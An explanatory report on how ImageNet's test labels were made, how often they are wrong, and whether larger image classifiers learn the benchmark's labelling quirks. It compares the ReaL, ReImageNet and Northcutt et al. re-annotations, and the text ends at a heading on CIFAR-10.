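# Do larger vision models learn the labelling quirks of their benchmarks? The evidence from re-annotated test sets

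## How ImageNet was labelled and how classifiers are scored on it

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs from the web, each labelled with a noun. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) described its first version, which held 3.2 million images. Since 2012 a fixed portion of it, ImageNet-1k, has been the standard test of image classification, the task of naming what a picture shows. This portion, called simply "ImageNet" from here on, has 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million training images, from which models learn, and 100,000 test images. The organisers never published the test labels, so researchers test their models on a separate set of 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class. A model's score is the share of these images for which its first choice matches the label. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), this score is still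 the most commonly reported number in visual recognition.

### From search query to label

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, one set per meaning. For each set, Deng and colleagues sent the synonyms to several image search engines; the project's poster, ImageNet (2009), lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. They added longer queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The searches returned an average of over 10,000 candidate pictures per class. Most were unusable, because only about 10% of image search results at the time were accurate.

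Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, filtered the candidate pictures. They saw a batch of candidates for one class, with its definition and a Wikipedia link, and marked every picture that contained such an object. Their instructions encouraged them to accept a picture regardless of what else was in it. Several workers voted on each picture, and it was included only if a convincing majority said yes. The size of the majority required depended on the class. Two yes votes and no dissent gave 97% confidence that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat.

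Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues gathered the validation and test images by the same method (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). They checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, a precision of 99.7%.

Every later estimate is much worse, and the likely reason is the question that the workers answered. As Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, point out, the label existed before anyone had looked at the picture. It was the class behind the search query. Workers could throw a picture out, but they could not move it to another class, and they did not know what the other classes were. Someone who sees a Staffordshire bull terrier under the heading "American Staffordshire terrier" has little reason to object. (If the organisers' own check also took each picture with its label alone, it would have let the same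 mistakes through.)

Tsipras and colleagues tested how well this kind of filtering works. They collected several plausible labels for each of 10,000 validation images, then asked new workers the original yes/no question about each label separately. For nearly 40% of the images, another label got at least as many yes votes as ImageNet's own. Workers often accepted as many as ten classes for a picture in which they saw only one object. They accepted far fewer when they had to choose between the candidates side by side.

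### What can be wrong with a label

An image's *original label* is the single class that ImageNet assigned to it. The most common problem is that this label is correct but incomplete. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) shows a picture labelled "computer mouse" that also contains objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a keyboard, a monitor, a printer and a desk. The labelled object is also not always the prominent one. In 650 of the 2,156 multi-object images that Tsipras and colleagues identified, most workers chose a different object as the main one.

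Other labels are plainly wrong. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a feather boa labelled "quill". A worker may have accepted the label because they were thinking only about quills.

Some pairs of ImageNet classes are effectively one class, such as "sunglasses" and "sunglass", or "laptop" and "notebook". WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires with the sun's rays, but that meaning was lost when the images were collected, and both classes contain sunglasses. Better visual recognition does not help a model predict which of the two labels an image has.

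Some images show nothing from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Kisel and colleagues found voles and tayras (a South American relative of the weasel) among the pictures labelled as weasels, minks, polecats and black-footed ferrets. ImageNet has no class for either animal.

### Original and corrected accuracy

Several teams have since collected *re-annotated labels* for the validation images, often allowing more than one per image. Two of these sets recur below: ReaL (Beyer and colleagues, 2020) and ReImageNet (Volkov and colleagues, August 2026). A *rejected label* is an original label that the re-annotators did not find in the image.

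Each model now has two scores. Write $p_i$ for its first choice on image $i$, $g_i$ for the original label and $L_i$ for the set of re-annotated labels. *Original accuracy* is the share of images with $p_i = g_i$. *Corrected accuracy* is the share with $p_i \in L_i$. Here is an invented test set of ten images, with two invented models:

| Image | Original label | Re-annotated labels | Model A | Model B |
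|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4: one clear object each | correct | the same | all four right | all four right |
| 5: a violin | violin | violin | violin | cello |
| 6: a computer on a desk | monitor | monitor, keyboard, desk | keyboard | monitor |
| 7: a portable computer | laptop | laptop, notebook | notebook | laptop |
| 8: a suspension bridge | pier | suspension bridge | suspension bridge | suspension bridge |
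| 9: a tiger | tiger cat | tiger | tiger | tiger cat |
| 10: a vole | weasel | none | mink | weasel |

On the original labels, A scores 5 out of 10 and B scores 8. Corrected accuracy excludes the vole image, since no answer to it could be right. On the remaining nine images A scores 9 and B scores 7, so the ranking reverses. B is worse than A at recognising objects but better at predicting their ImageNet labels. Real models differ far less than A and B do, but every effect in dispute is some mixture of the cases in these rows.

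Papers apply this definition differently. Beyer and colleagues leave out images with no valid class, as do Volkov and colleagues and this report. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any answer to those images as correct. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) uses a narrower version. It replaces a wrong label only where human checkers agreed on a single other class, and drops the images on which they could not settle on one.

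### The models

Most of the models in this report are *supervised*, meaning that they were trained on ImageNet's own training labels. A *zero-shot* model instead uses the class names to classify the images, without being trained on those labels for the task. A model's *capacity* is how complex a pattern it can fit. The usual rough measure of capacity is the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training.

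| Model | What it is | Original accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | the 2012 network that began the deep-learning era in vision | 56.4% |
| VGG-16 | a deeper network of the same general type | 71.6% |
| ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 | one design at three depths; the number counts layers | 76.1% (ResNet-50), 78.2% (ResNet-152) |
| NASNet | a network whose layout came from automated search | 82.6% (large version) |
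| Noisy Student (EfficientNet-L2) | a very large network that also trained on labels produced by an earlier model | 88.4% |
| EVA-02 | a recent supervised model, the most accurate in the ReImageNet comparison | 91.3% |
| SigLIP, SigLIP 2 | zero-shot models that learned from pictures paired with web text | 86.7% (largest version) |
| Multimodal language models | chatbots that accept images, such as GPT-5.4 | 72.5% (GPT-5.4) |

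The figures down to Noisy Student come from Beyer and colleagues, and the last three rows come from Volkov and colleagues. Volkov and colleagues left out images with no valid class, so their figures slightly overstate accuracy compared with the others. A multimodal language model names the object in its own words, so a second program has to find the ImageNet class name closest in meaning.

### Mistakes that a model can predict

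Whether a wrong label in the test set affects all models equally depends on the kind of mistake.

Suppose an image search for "violin" returned a picture of a teapot and the workers approved it. Nothing in the picture suggests "violin", so a good model that has never seen it will predict "teapot" and be marked wrong. A model that guessed at random among the other 999 labels would have one chance in 999 of matching the wrong label. Mistakes like this lower every model's score, and no model can learn to predict them on unseen images.

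ImageNet has no kayak class, and Kisel and colleagues (2024) found that every validation image labelled "canoe" shows a kayak. Many training images labelled "canoe" also show kayaks, so a supervised model learns to label kayaks "canoe" and is scored as correct when it does so on new images. Labelling kayaks "canoe" is a *labelling quirk*, a pattern in the original labelling that does not follow from what the images show but is regular enough for a model to learn and repeat on new images. A zero-shot model has only the class name to rely on. When Kisel and colleagues gave OpenCLIP, a zero-shot model, the name "canoe", it classified 48% of these validation images correctly. When they changed the name to "kayak", it classified all of them correctly.

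Labelling quirks can also determine which of several objects in a picture supplies its label. Tsipras and colleagues describe pictures of soldiers labelled "pickelhaube", the spiked Prussian helmet. People mostly say the main object is the uniform. But uniforms are common in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", while the helmet is rare in pictures labelled "military uniform", so a model that detects both is more likely to be marked correct if it answers "pickelhaube".

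Some regular mistakes are harder to exploit than this one. Going by OpenCLIP's predictions, nearly a quarter of the training images labelled "tiger cat" show tigers. But tigers have their own class, and almost all of its images show tigers, so "tiger" is still the best guess at the label of a new tiger image. To exploit the mistake, a model would have to find features that distinguish the mislabelled tigers from the rest. A model with more capacity would plausibly find more of these features.

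Northcutt and colleagues concluded from their human checks that ImageNet's label errors are mainly systematic. They add that learning these errors is not overfitting in the classical sense, since the models never saw the test images. The models learned from training labels that were produced by the same process as the test labels.

In the 625 classes that Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated, 2,972 images had a rejected label. By a rough calculation from the accuracies they report, EVA-02 still gave the original label, or a listed synonym, on about 1,800 of these (61%), far more than random errors could produce. Some of these matches may not be learned quirks, because some of the rejected labels may be right after all, and a model could mistake a mink for a weasel without learning the error from ImageNet's labels.

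### How many labels are wrong

Published estimates of the share of ImageNet validation images with labelling problems range from 6% to 20%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag images whose labels clashed with a trained model's predictions. It flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 images. Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each one, and the label counted as an error if fewer than three of them chose it over the alternatives (the model's suggestion, both, or neither). This found 2,916 errors, just under 6% of the total. That figure is a minimum, because nobody had checked the other 89% of the images. Experts then examined 1,000 unflagged images, one from each class, and judged 16% of them to be mislabelled. Applying that rate to all the unflagged images adds about 14 percentage points, for a total of roughly 20%.

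Of those 16 points, however, 9.1 come from images that contain both the labelled object and another one, so the original label is incomplete but not false. Removing such images from both the flagged and the unflagged part leaves a flagged share of about 11%.

That is close to the figure from ReImageNet, for which trained annotators labelled all 50,000 images from scratch. Volkov and colleagues put the share of incorrect labels at about 12%. They counted 4,150 images with a rejected label and another 1,886 with no valid class, which together make 12.1%. Roughly one label in eight or nine therefore looks wrong in the strict sense. They report separately that 33.3% of the images have more than one correct label, and in most of those the original label is one of the correct ones.

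### The question in dispute

The best models in the table differ by only a few points of accuracy on the original labels, which is less than the share of labels that are wrong. A new model that scores higher than an old one may therefore be better at recognising objects, better at predicting the labels ImageNet's labelling process would give them, or both. The scores alone don't show how much of the improvement comes from predicting the labels.

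Beyer and colleagues hold that a significant part of the recent progress on ImageNet comes from models learning its labelling quirks, because recent gains shrink when the same models are scored on re-annotated labels. Northcutt and colleagues argue that small models such as ResNet-18 beat much larger ones on mislabelled images, so a small model may be the better choice wherever labels are bad. A third view is that the progress is real, because models that do better on the original labels generally do better on the corrected ones too and make fewer outright mistakes. A fourth view is that a gap between the two scores may not be caused by flaws in the old labels, because the new labels depend on their makers' class definitions and on suggestions from models.

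## The case that recent gains were partly fit to the labels

If models have learned ImageNet's labelling quirks, some of their gains should disappear when other people relabel the same images. Beyer and colleagues tested this with ReaL. They also compared the models with a hypothetical guesser that recognises every object in ImageNet's images but doesn't know its labelling quirks. The first test is better evidence for learned quirks than the second.

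### From model guesses to new labels

People who relabel ImageNet need a shortlist because nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind. Beyer and colleagues built theirs from the predictions of 19 models. The list for each image contained the original label, every model's top prediction, and other classes to which the models gave unusually high scores. This came to 13 candidates per image, most of which were wrong.

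To shorten the lists, five computer vision experts labelled 256 images. The team then searched all subsets of the 19 models for the one whose suggestions were most often right while covering at least 97% of the experts' labels. The chosen subset had six models, ranging from VGG-16 to BiT-L, a large Google model that was trained on another photo collection before ImageNet. This reduced the lists to 7.4 candidates per image, of which 28% were correct.

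On 25,111 images, all the models agreed with the original label. The team kept those labels without asking human raters, so any mistake that all the models had learned stayed in ReaL. The other 24,889 images went to raters on a crowdsourcing platform. ImageNet's original workers had judged one label at a time, but these raters saw up to eight candidate labels beside the image and answered yes, no or maybe to each, where "yes" meant they were 95% sure the object was there. The team split images with more than eight candidates into several tasks, which made 37,988 tasks in all, and five people did each one.

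The five answers often conflicted. A simple majority vote produced labels that were 90.8% correct by the experts' standard, but it missed 28% of the labels that the experts had given. Beyer and colleagues instead used Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which estimates how reliable each rater is. The method starts with a rough consensus and measures how often each rater disagrees with it. It then recomputes the consensus, giving more weight to the reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

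If an image's original label was an animal, the team added that label as a sixth vote, because ordinary raters can't tell many species and breeds apart. The team ended up with 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and dropped the remaining 3,163 images because no candidate label survived.

### Gains that shrink under the new labels

Beyer and colleagues scored their models on the original labels and the ReaL labels, ordered the models by original accuracy and fitted a straight line to each half. Each extra point of original accuracy came with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy in the weaker half, but only 0.51 in the stronger half.

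Refitting the lines to the accuracies in the paper's appendix gives slopes somewhat higher than the published ones: 0.97 for the weaker 15 models and 0.58 for the stronger 14. This refit leaves out an ensemble of three of the other models. Much of the difference comes from AlexNet, which strongly affects the fitted line because it scores five points below the next-worst model. Excluding AlexNet and four models that learned from only 10% of the training labels gives slopes of 0.84 and 0.53, close to the published ones. Beyer and colleagues may have fitted their lines to fewer models than they list. With or without the five excluded models, the slope is 0.3 to 0.4 lower for the stronger models than for the weaker ones.

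They report that this fall is statistically significant (p < 0.001). That p-value is probably too low, because the calculation treats the models as independent and many of them are closely related. For example, six of the 29 are variants of one training method, S4L.

A model that improved only at recognition should have a slope slightly above 1. ResNet-50 scores 76.1% on the original labels and 82.9% on ReaL, a ratio of 0.92. Suppose a better model keeps the same ratio because it chooses among valid answers in the same way. Each extra point of original accuracy then comes with 1/0.92, or about 1.09, points of ReaL accuracy, so the expected slope is 1.09. The slope for the weaker models is fairly close to that, while the slope for the stronger ones is about half of it.

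Between ResNet-50 and Noisy Student, accuracy rose by 12.3 points on the original labels and by 7.6 on ReaL. The models rank in nearly the same order on ReaL, so they did improve, but by less than the original labels suggested. The evidence from the best models is mixed. Noisy Student beats BiT-L by 0.83 points on the original labels but by only 0.01 on ReaL. However, Beyer and colleagues' ensemble of the three best models beat Noisy Student by 0.65 points on both.

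The original labels match ReaL on 90.0% of the images, while Noisy Student and BiT-L each match it on slightly more than 90.5%. A future model that reproduced every original label would therefore score 90.0% on ReaL, lower than Noisy Student already does. If ReaL is right, closing the 11.6-point gap between Noisy Student and a perfect score on the original labels would bring no net improvement in recognition. This conclusion depends heavily on ReaL's accuracy, because the difference between 90.0% and 90.5% is only about 250 images, and ReaL certainly has more errors than that.

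### What the gap between the two scores measures

The shrinking gains are easier to interpret with a little accounting. A model's answer to an image can be right under both sets of labels, under neither, or under just one. Let $n$ be the share of images on which it is right only under the new labels, and $o$ the share on which it is right only under the old ones. Answers that are right under both count equally towards both scores, so they cancel:

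$$\text{corrected accuracy} - \text{original accuracy} = n - o$$

A model's gap can be zero even when some of its answers are right under only one of the two sets of labels. In the table of ten images above, leaving out the vole, the invented Model A has four answers that are right only under the new labels and none that are right only under the old, so its gap is four images. The invented Model B has one of each (the bridge and the tiger), so its gap is zero.

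Here is the gap for some of the models that Beyer and colleagues scored:

| Model | Original accuracy | ReaL accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.36% | 62.88% | 6.5 |
| VGG-16 | 71.56% | 79.01% | 7.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.10% | 82.94% | 6.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.24% | 84.79% | 6.6 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.60% | 87.56% | 5.0 |
| BiT-L | 87.55% | 90.54% | 3.0 |
| Noisy Student | 88.38% | 90.55% | 2.2 |
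| The original labels themselves | 100% | 90.02% | −10.0 |

The gap grows from AlexNet to VGG-16, as one would expect if models were simply recognising more things, because a model that gives more valid answers will also give more that happen to differ from the original label. The gap then shrinks, and by Noisy Student it is two thirds smaller. It can also shrink within a single design. When Beyer and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for ten times as long, its accuracy on the original labels barely changed, but it lost 0.9 points on ReaL.

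For the gap to shrink, $n$ must fall or $o$ must rise. Either change could come from learned quirks, but either could also come from better recognition:

| Change | Through labelling quirks | Through better recognition |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ falls: fewer valid answers differ from the original label | The model has learned which of several objects ImageNet tends to label, such as the helmet and not the uniform | The model names the most prominent object more often, and the original label usually refers to that object |
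| $o$ rises: more answers repeat an original label that the raters rejected | The model has learned a regular mistake, such as "canoe" for a kayak | The model recognises a species that the raters got wrong, and its correct answer counts as an error |

So the narrowing shows that the stronger models agree with the original labels more closely than we would expect from their recognition ability if they otherwise behaved like ResNet-50. It doesn't show which column of the table accounts for the closer agreement.

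There is a complication with the ReaL figures. The accounting requires both scores to come from the same images, but Beyer and colleagues report original accuracy on all 50,000 images and ReaL accuracy on the 46,837 that they kept. The dropped images are 6.3% of the total, so the published gap is really

$$n - o + 0.063 \times (\text{accuracy on kept images} - \text{accuracy on dropped images})$$

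where both accuracies are on the original labels. The dropped images are presumably harder, which inflates every gap in the table. If Noisy Student did 20 points worse on them, for instance, 1.3 of its 2.2 points would come from the dropping alone.

This could explain the whole narrowing only if the difference in brackets were about 74 points larger for ResNet-50 than for Noisy Student. ResNet-50 would have to match almost none of the original labels on the dropped images, while Noisy Student did about as well on them as on the other images, which is hard to believe. But it could quite possibly account for a point or so of the narrowing.

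ReImageNet avoids the problem, because Volkov and colleagues scored both sets of labels on the same 48,114 images. The gap between corrected and original accuracy is 0.70 points for the network behind Noisy Student and 0.05 for EVA-02. Between these two models, original accuracy rose by 1.5 points and corrected accuracy by 0.9, a slope of 0.57. From EfficientNetV2, a somewhat weaker supervised model, to Noisy Student's network, the slope is 0.83. Three models are weak evidence of a trend, but labels from different annotators working six years later show the same pattern of gains that carry over only in part.

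EVA-02's gap is only 0.05 points, but it is the difference between two much larger numbers. The re-annotators rejected the original label on 4,150 of the images. EVA-02 gave an answer they accepted on about 1,400 of those, so $n$ is at least 2.9%. Given the small gap, $o$ must be almost as large, which fits the earlier estimate that EVA-02 often repeats rejected labels.

Volkov and colleagues' annotators also found no ImageNet class in 1,886 images. Corrected accuracy excludes these images, but original accuracy as researchers normally report it includes them. EVA-02's original accuracy is 91.33% without them and 90.73% with them, which implies that it gave the original label on about 75% of them. These matches account for 2.8 percentage points of its score on the full set, even though, according to the annotators, no label for these images could be right.

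Some of this may be sensible guessing, since a vole looks a bit like a weasel. The same calculation for the chatbot GPT-5.4 gives about 40%. GPT-5.4 matches fewer original labels than EVA-02 on both sets of images, but the gap is wider on these images (35 points) than on the others (19 points).

### The guesser that knows every object

Beyer and colleagues' second test looks at images with more than one valid label. They imagined an "unbiased oracle", a model that always picks one of an image's ReaL labels at random. If an image has $k$ valid labels and the original label is one of them, the oracle matches it with probability $1/k$. Its expected accuracy on a class is the average of $1/k$ over the images in that class. If nothing in an image indicated which valid label ImageNet had chosen, no model could do better than this except by luck.

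The team used only images whose original label was among the ReaL labels. They selected 253 classes on which the oracle scores below 90%, excluding fine-grained animal classes, where raters make many mistakes. Their clearest example is "desktop computer". More than three quarters of the pictures with that label also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so the oracle scores 29.9%, while Noisy Student scores 71.1%.

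| Class | Oracle | VGG-16 | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 29.9% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Muzzle | 73.8% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Convertible | 73.0% | 78.6% | 97.6% |
| Cucumber | 74.2% | 70.5% | 93.2% |
| Swing | 87.5% | 72.0% | 100% |

Beyer and colleagues also sorted each model's 253 class accuracies from lowest to highest and plotted them as a curve. The curves for BiT-L and Noisy Student lie entirely above the oracle's. From this they inferred that the top models had overfitted to label biases, and that this may be why their gains carried over only partly to ReaL.

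The result shows that the original label is more predictable than a random choice among valid ones, but it is much weaker evidence about *recent* gains. VGG-16 dates from 2014, and it already scored twice as high as the oracle on "desktop computer". The percentages fit a class of 45 images, in which case VGG-16 got 27 right and Noisy Student, six years later, got 32.

A model can also score higher than the oracle without learning any new quirk. Its accuracy on a class is the share of pictures in which it names something valid, multiplied by the share of those answers that match the original label. If a model names a valid object in 75% of the cucumber pictures, and 90% of those answers are "cucumber", it scores 68%, below the oracle's 74%. A better model that has the same preference but always names a valid object scores 90%, and the whole gain comes from recognition. Evidence that the preference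 itself has grown has to come from the slopes and the gap.

An oracle that names a valid object at random would match the original label on at most 83.4% of the whole test set. Volkov and colleagues sorted the ReaL images by whether the ReaL labels include the original one. It is the only ReaL label on 35,811 images, one of several on 6,495, and missing on 4,531. The oracle would match it every time in the first group, at most half the time in the second, and never in the third. Noisy Student scores 88.4% on the original labels, even though it makes recognition errors and the oracle makes none. At least five points of that accuracy must therefore come from something other than naming valid objects at random.

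But the five-point excess depends on the raters being right. If half of their 4,531 rejections were wrong, the oracle's ceiling would rise to about 88% and the excess would almost disappear.

Some of the 253 classes apparently have no labelling pattern for models to exploit, including pairs such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and "bathtub" and "tub". Tsipras and colleagues tested 28 models on ten such pairs that human annotators also confused. No model could tell the two classes in a pair apart much better than chance, and accuracy on these classes had barely moved as models improved elsewhere. This is probably because image searches for the two names returned much the same pictures. The models' advantage over the oracle must therefore come mostly from pictures that contain several different objects.

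### Do models just name the main object?

A random choice is a strange standard for those pictures, because a person who sees a convertible doesn't say "car wheel" half the time. If the original label usually refers to the most prominent object, a model that names that object will easily beat the oracle without learning any labelling quirks.

Models tend to name the most prominent object in an image. ReImageNet's annotators drew a box around each object, so Volkov and colleagues could check which object a model had named. On the 16,666 images with several labels, EVA-02's answer matched the largest box 59% of the time, the second-largest 33% and the fifth-largest 10%. GPT-5.4 also favoured the largest box (51%), so the preference does not come only from supervised training on ImageNet's labels. Size is only a rough measure of prominence, however. The annotators marked a small hockey puck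 as dominant in one picture but did not mark a doormat that fills most of another.

The best answer to the objection comes from Tsipras and colleagues, who asked people directly. They showed each picture to nine workers with a shortlist of plausible labels that always included the original one. The workers ticked a label for every distinct object and then chose the main object. In 650 of the 2,156 multi-object images, most of them chose something other than the original label. For example, they thought the main object was an assault rifle in a picture labelled "bulletproof vest" and a fountain in one labelled "ladle".

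Naming the main object never gives the original label on these 650 images, because the set includes only images where the two differ. If models relied only on prominence, they should do worse here than a random choice among the objects. Tsipras and colleagues found that models do much better than random choice, even on a stricter set of 275 images where the workers largely agreed about the main object. The models are therefore using something in the images, other than what people consider the main object, to predict the ImageNet label.

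Their explanation, as with the "pickelhaube" example, is that the more distinctive object in a scene is the better clue to the label. It is debatable whether this is a flaw, since someone describing a photo of a soldier in a spiked helmet might well mention the helmet first. But the rule comes from how ImageNet's pictures were collected, and a model that follows it will score higher on ImageNet than on pictures collected differently.

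Some of the 650 images are ambiguous. One example in the paper by Tsipras and colleagues has the original label "feather boa", and its shortlist includes both "sunglasses" and "sunglass". Workers who are not experts may also have picked the right dog but the wrong breed, in which case they disagreed with the original label about the name and not about which object mattered. The stricter set probably contains fewer of these cases, but it covers less than 3% of the 10,000 images in the study.

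ReImageNet offers a small second check. On 323 images with several labels, the annotators marked objects of only one class as dominant. EVA-02 named that class on 74% of these images, compared with 80% for the chatbot GPT-5.4, 82% for Gemma 4 and 68% for Qwen3-VL. Yet on multi-label images in general, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 name a valid object far less often than EVA-02 does (77% and 76%, against 91%). Skill at spotting the main object therefore doesn't explain why EVA-02 predicts the original labels so much better than the chatbots do.

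The 650 images are 6.5% of the sample. Picking one of the objects in each image at random would match the original label on a little under half of them, so perfect knowledge of ImageNet's labelling habits would add roughly three and a half points of accuracy. Real models gain less than this maximum from this one source. The maximum is still large compared with the differences between leading models, and it is not far below the 4.7 points by which the gap narrowed between ResNet-50 and Noisy Student.

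Tsipras and colleagues also found that the workers' choice of main object matched the original label on only about 80% of all images. EfficientNet-B7, the best model they tested, predicted that label with 84.6% accuracy. It did better than people choosing from a shortlist partly because it was better at telling dog breeds apart. The study shows that models used cues other than prominence by 2020, but it didn't include BiT-L or Noisy Student, so it doesn't show that the strongest models used those cues more.

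## The case that smaller models do better where labels are wrong

A picture labelled "pickelhaube" does contain the helmet, so it is debatable whether a model that repeats the label has made a mistake. Northcutt and colleagues looked at clearer cases, images on which human checkers rejected the original label and agreed on a different one. If the checkers are right, a model that gives the original label is wrong. Large models made this mistake more often than ResNet-18 did, which is the basis for the advice to prefer small models where labels are bad. The measurements on these images are striking, though less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. The advice has much weaker support, and its best-known number comes from a copy of ResNet-50 that performed unusually badly.

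### Confident learning

Northcutt and colleagues flagged suspicious labels with an algorithm called *confident learning*. It needs class probabilities for every test image from a model that was not trained on those images. For ImageNet they used a pretrained ResNet-50.

The algorithm starts by estimating how often images of one class carry the label of another. For each class $j$ it computes a threshold $t_j$, which is the average probability that the model gives to $j$ on images labelled $j$. It then fills in a table with a row for each label and a column for each likely true class:

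$$C_{ij} = \text{number of images labelled } i \text{ whose probability for class } j \text{ is at least } t_j$$

An image that passes several thresholds counts only for the class with the highest probability, and an image that passes none doesn't count. Each class needs its own threshold because models assign higher probabilities to some classes than to others. A probability of 60% might be low for a zebra but high for one of two similar terrier breeds.

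Next, the algorithm scales each row up to the actual number of images with that label. Suppose 40 of the 50 images labelled "tiger cat" pass a threshold, 30 as tiger cats and 10 as tigers. Scaling these counts to 50 gives 37.5 tiger cats and 12.5 tigers, so about a quarter of the labels look wrong. Adding up the apparent errors in all the rows gives an estimate for the whole test set, which was 5,440 for ImageNet.

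This is only a number, and the algorithm still has to choose which images to flag. It ranks them by their margin, the probability of the original label $g$ minus the highest probability of any other class:

$$\text{margin} = \hat p_g - \max_{j \neq g} \hat p_j$$

Human checkers review the 5,440 images with the lowest margins. If the model gives an image labelled "tiger cat" 5% for "tiger cat" and 90% for "tiger", the margin is −0.85, so the image would be among the first checked.

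The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. This accounts for people being more likely to label a tiger "cheetah" than "CD player", but not for a blurred photo of a tiger being easier to mislabel than a clear one. The method also relies on a model trained on ImageNet's own labels. If that model has learned to label kayaks as canoes, the method won't flag a kayak labelled "canoe".

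### The correctable set

The five workers who judged each flagged image saw it beside typical examples of two classes, the original label and the model's favourite alternative, in random order. They spent about five seconds on each image. Their votes divide the 2,916 confirmed errors as follows:

| What most workers saw | Images |
|---|---|
| The model's suggestion only | 1,428 |
| Both classes | 597 |
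| Neither class | 293 |
| No majority for any answer | 598 |

The 1,428 images in the top row, the only ones that received a new label, are the *correctable set*. Dropping the other 1,488 left 48,512 images. The *noise prevalence*, $N$, is the correctable set's share of those 48,512, or 2.9%.

Some of the new labels are wrong too. In one image labelled "tick", the workers accepted the suggestion "scorpion", but the animal is a camel spider, which is neither. The paper's three authors and an experienced data labeller later re-examined 934 flagged images, one from each class that had any. The workers had put 205 of these in the correctable set, but the experts put only 165 there. By the experts' standard, at least 40 of the workers' 205 corrections (about a fifth) were mistaken.

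### Rankings that turn over

Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 publicly available pretrained models from the neural network libraries PyTorch and Keras. Correcting the labels hardly changed the models' ranking on the full test set, but changed it drastically on the correctable set.

The table shows seven of the 34 models. The whole-test-set scores come from *Benchmarking Keras and PyTorch Pre-Trained Models* (Northcutt, 2019), which tested the same downloaded models. The other columns cover only the correctable set, and the last one compares each model's rank there under the original labels with its rank under the corrected ones.

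| Model | Whole test set, original labels | Gives original label | Gives corrected label | Gives another answer | Rank of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large (Keras) | 80.8% | 19.6% | 66.3% | 14.1% | 1 → 29 |
| Xception (Keras) | 77.2% | 17.7% | 68.3% | 14.1% | 2 → 24 |
| ResNet-152 (PyTorch) | 77.6% | 15.3% | 70.5% | 14.3% | 5 → 16 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 75.1% | 13.5% | 73.7% | 12.7% | 20 → 2 |
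| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 70.4% | 14.9% | 66.8% | 18.3% | 9 → 28 |
| ResNet-18 (PyTorch) | 68.4% | 6.5% | 82.4% | 11.1% | 34 → 1 |
| AlexNet (PyTorch) | 54.5% | 11.1% | 59.0% | 30.0% | 31 → 34 |

The comparison between NASNet and ResNet-18 is the best evidence for the view that larger models learn more labelling quirks. NASNet repeats the wrong original label three times as often as ResNet-18. ResNet-18 scores 16.1 points higher on the corrected labels, with 13.1 of those points coming from repeating fewer original labels and 3.0 from making fewer other mistakes. With 1,428 images, a difference this large can't be sampling luck.

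NASNet also seems to recognise most of the objects it mislabels. Its top five answers include the corrected label on 96.6% of the correctable set, compared with 99.6% for ResNet-18. So on about 30% of these images, NASNet ranks the corrected label second to fifth, often with the original label first. When Northcutt and colleagues counted the top five answers for all the models, the negative relationship between the two scores disappeared. It remained when they counted only first answers but required four or all five workers to agree on the correction, which cut the set to 960 and 468 images respectively.

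The ranking on the whole test set stays the same because the correctable set is so small. Correcting its labels raises ResNet-18's score on the 48,512 images by about 2.2 points and NASNet's by about 1.4. This reduces NASNet's lead, which was more than 12 points, by 0.9 points.

### How general the pattern is

Northcutt and colleagues write that the models that do best on the original labels do worst on the corrected ones. That is true of NASNet and Xception, but the three lowest-ranked models under the corrected labels are AlexNet and two versions of SqueezeNet, a network designed to be very small. These three are also the worst on the whole test set.

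Rank correlations give a fairer picture. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Across all 34 models, the correlation between accuracy on the whole test set and corrected accuracy on the correctable set is +0.34, so better models do slightly better on the mislabelled images too. But this average hides two opposite trends. Among the 17 weaker models the correlation is +0.56, and among the 17 stronger ones it is −0.54. (If the models are instead ranked by how often they give the original label within the correctable set, the overall figure is −0.13.)

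Plausibly, weak models improve on mislabelled images by learning to recognise more things, but beyond a certain point, further improvement on the benchmark comes with repeating more of its errors. This resembles the pattern in ReaL, where the gap between corrected and original accuracy grew from AlexNet to VGG-16 and shrank among the best models. However, many of the 34 models are closely related, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 34 independent models.

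ResNet-18 is also an outlier. It gets 82.4% of the corrected labels right, while the other 33 models all score between 59.0% and 73.7%. Within the PyTorch ResNets, accuracy falls by ten points from 18 layers to 34 and then barely changes:

| Layers | 18 | 34 | 50 | 101 | 152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected accuracy on the correctable set | 82.4% | 72.6% | 73.7% | 72.0% | 70.5% |

If capacity alone caused the effect, the decline should be more gradual. Some of the jump may come from how the images were selected. The ranks in the middle of the list mean little, because the models in 2nd and 20th place differ by only 62 images.

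Parameter counts don't predict the order well either. Keras lists 143.7 million parameters for VGG-19, more than for NASNet-large (88.9 million), yet PyTorch's VGG-19 comes 8th on the corrected labels. MobileNetV2 has only 3.5 million and comes 22nd. The two copies of ResNet-50 have the same design and capacity, but one comes 2nd and the other 28th.

### The same test on CIFAR-10

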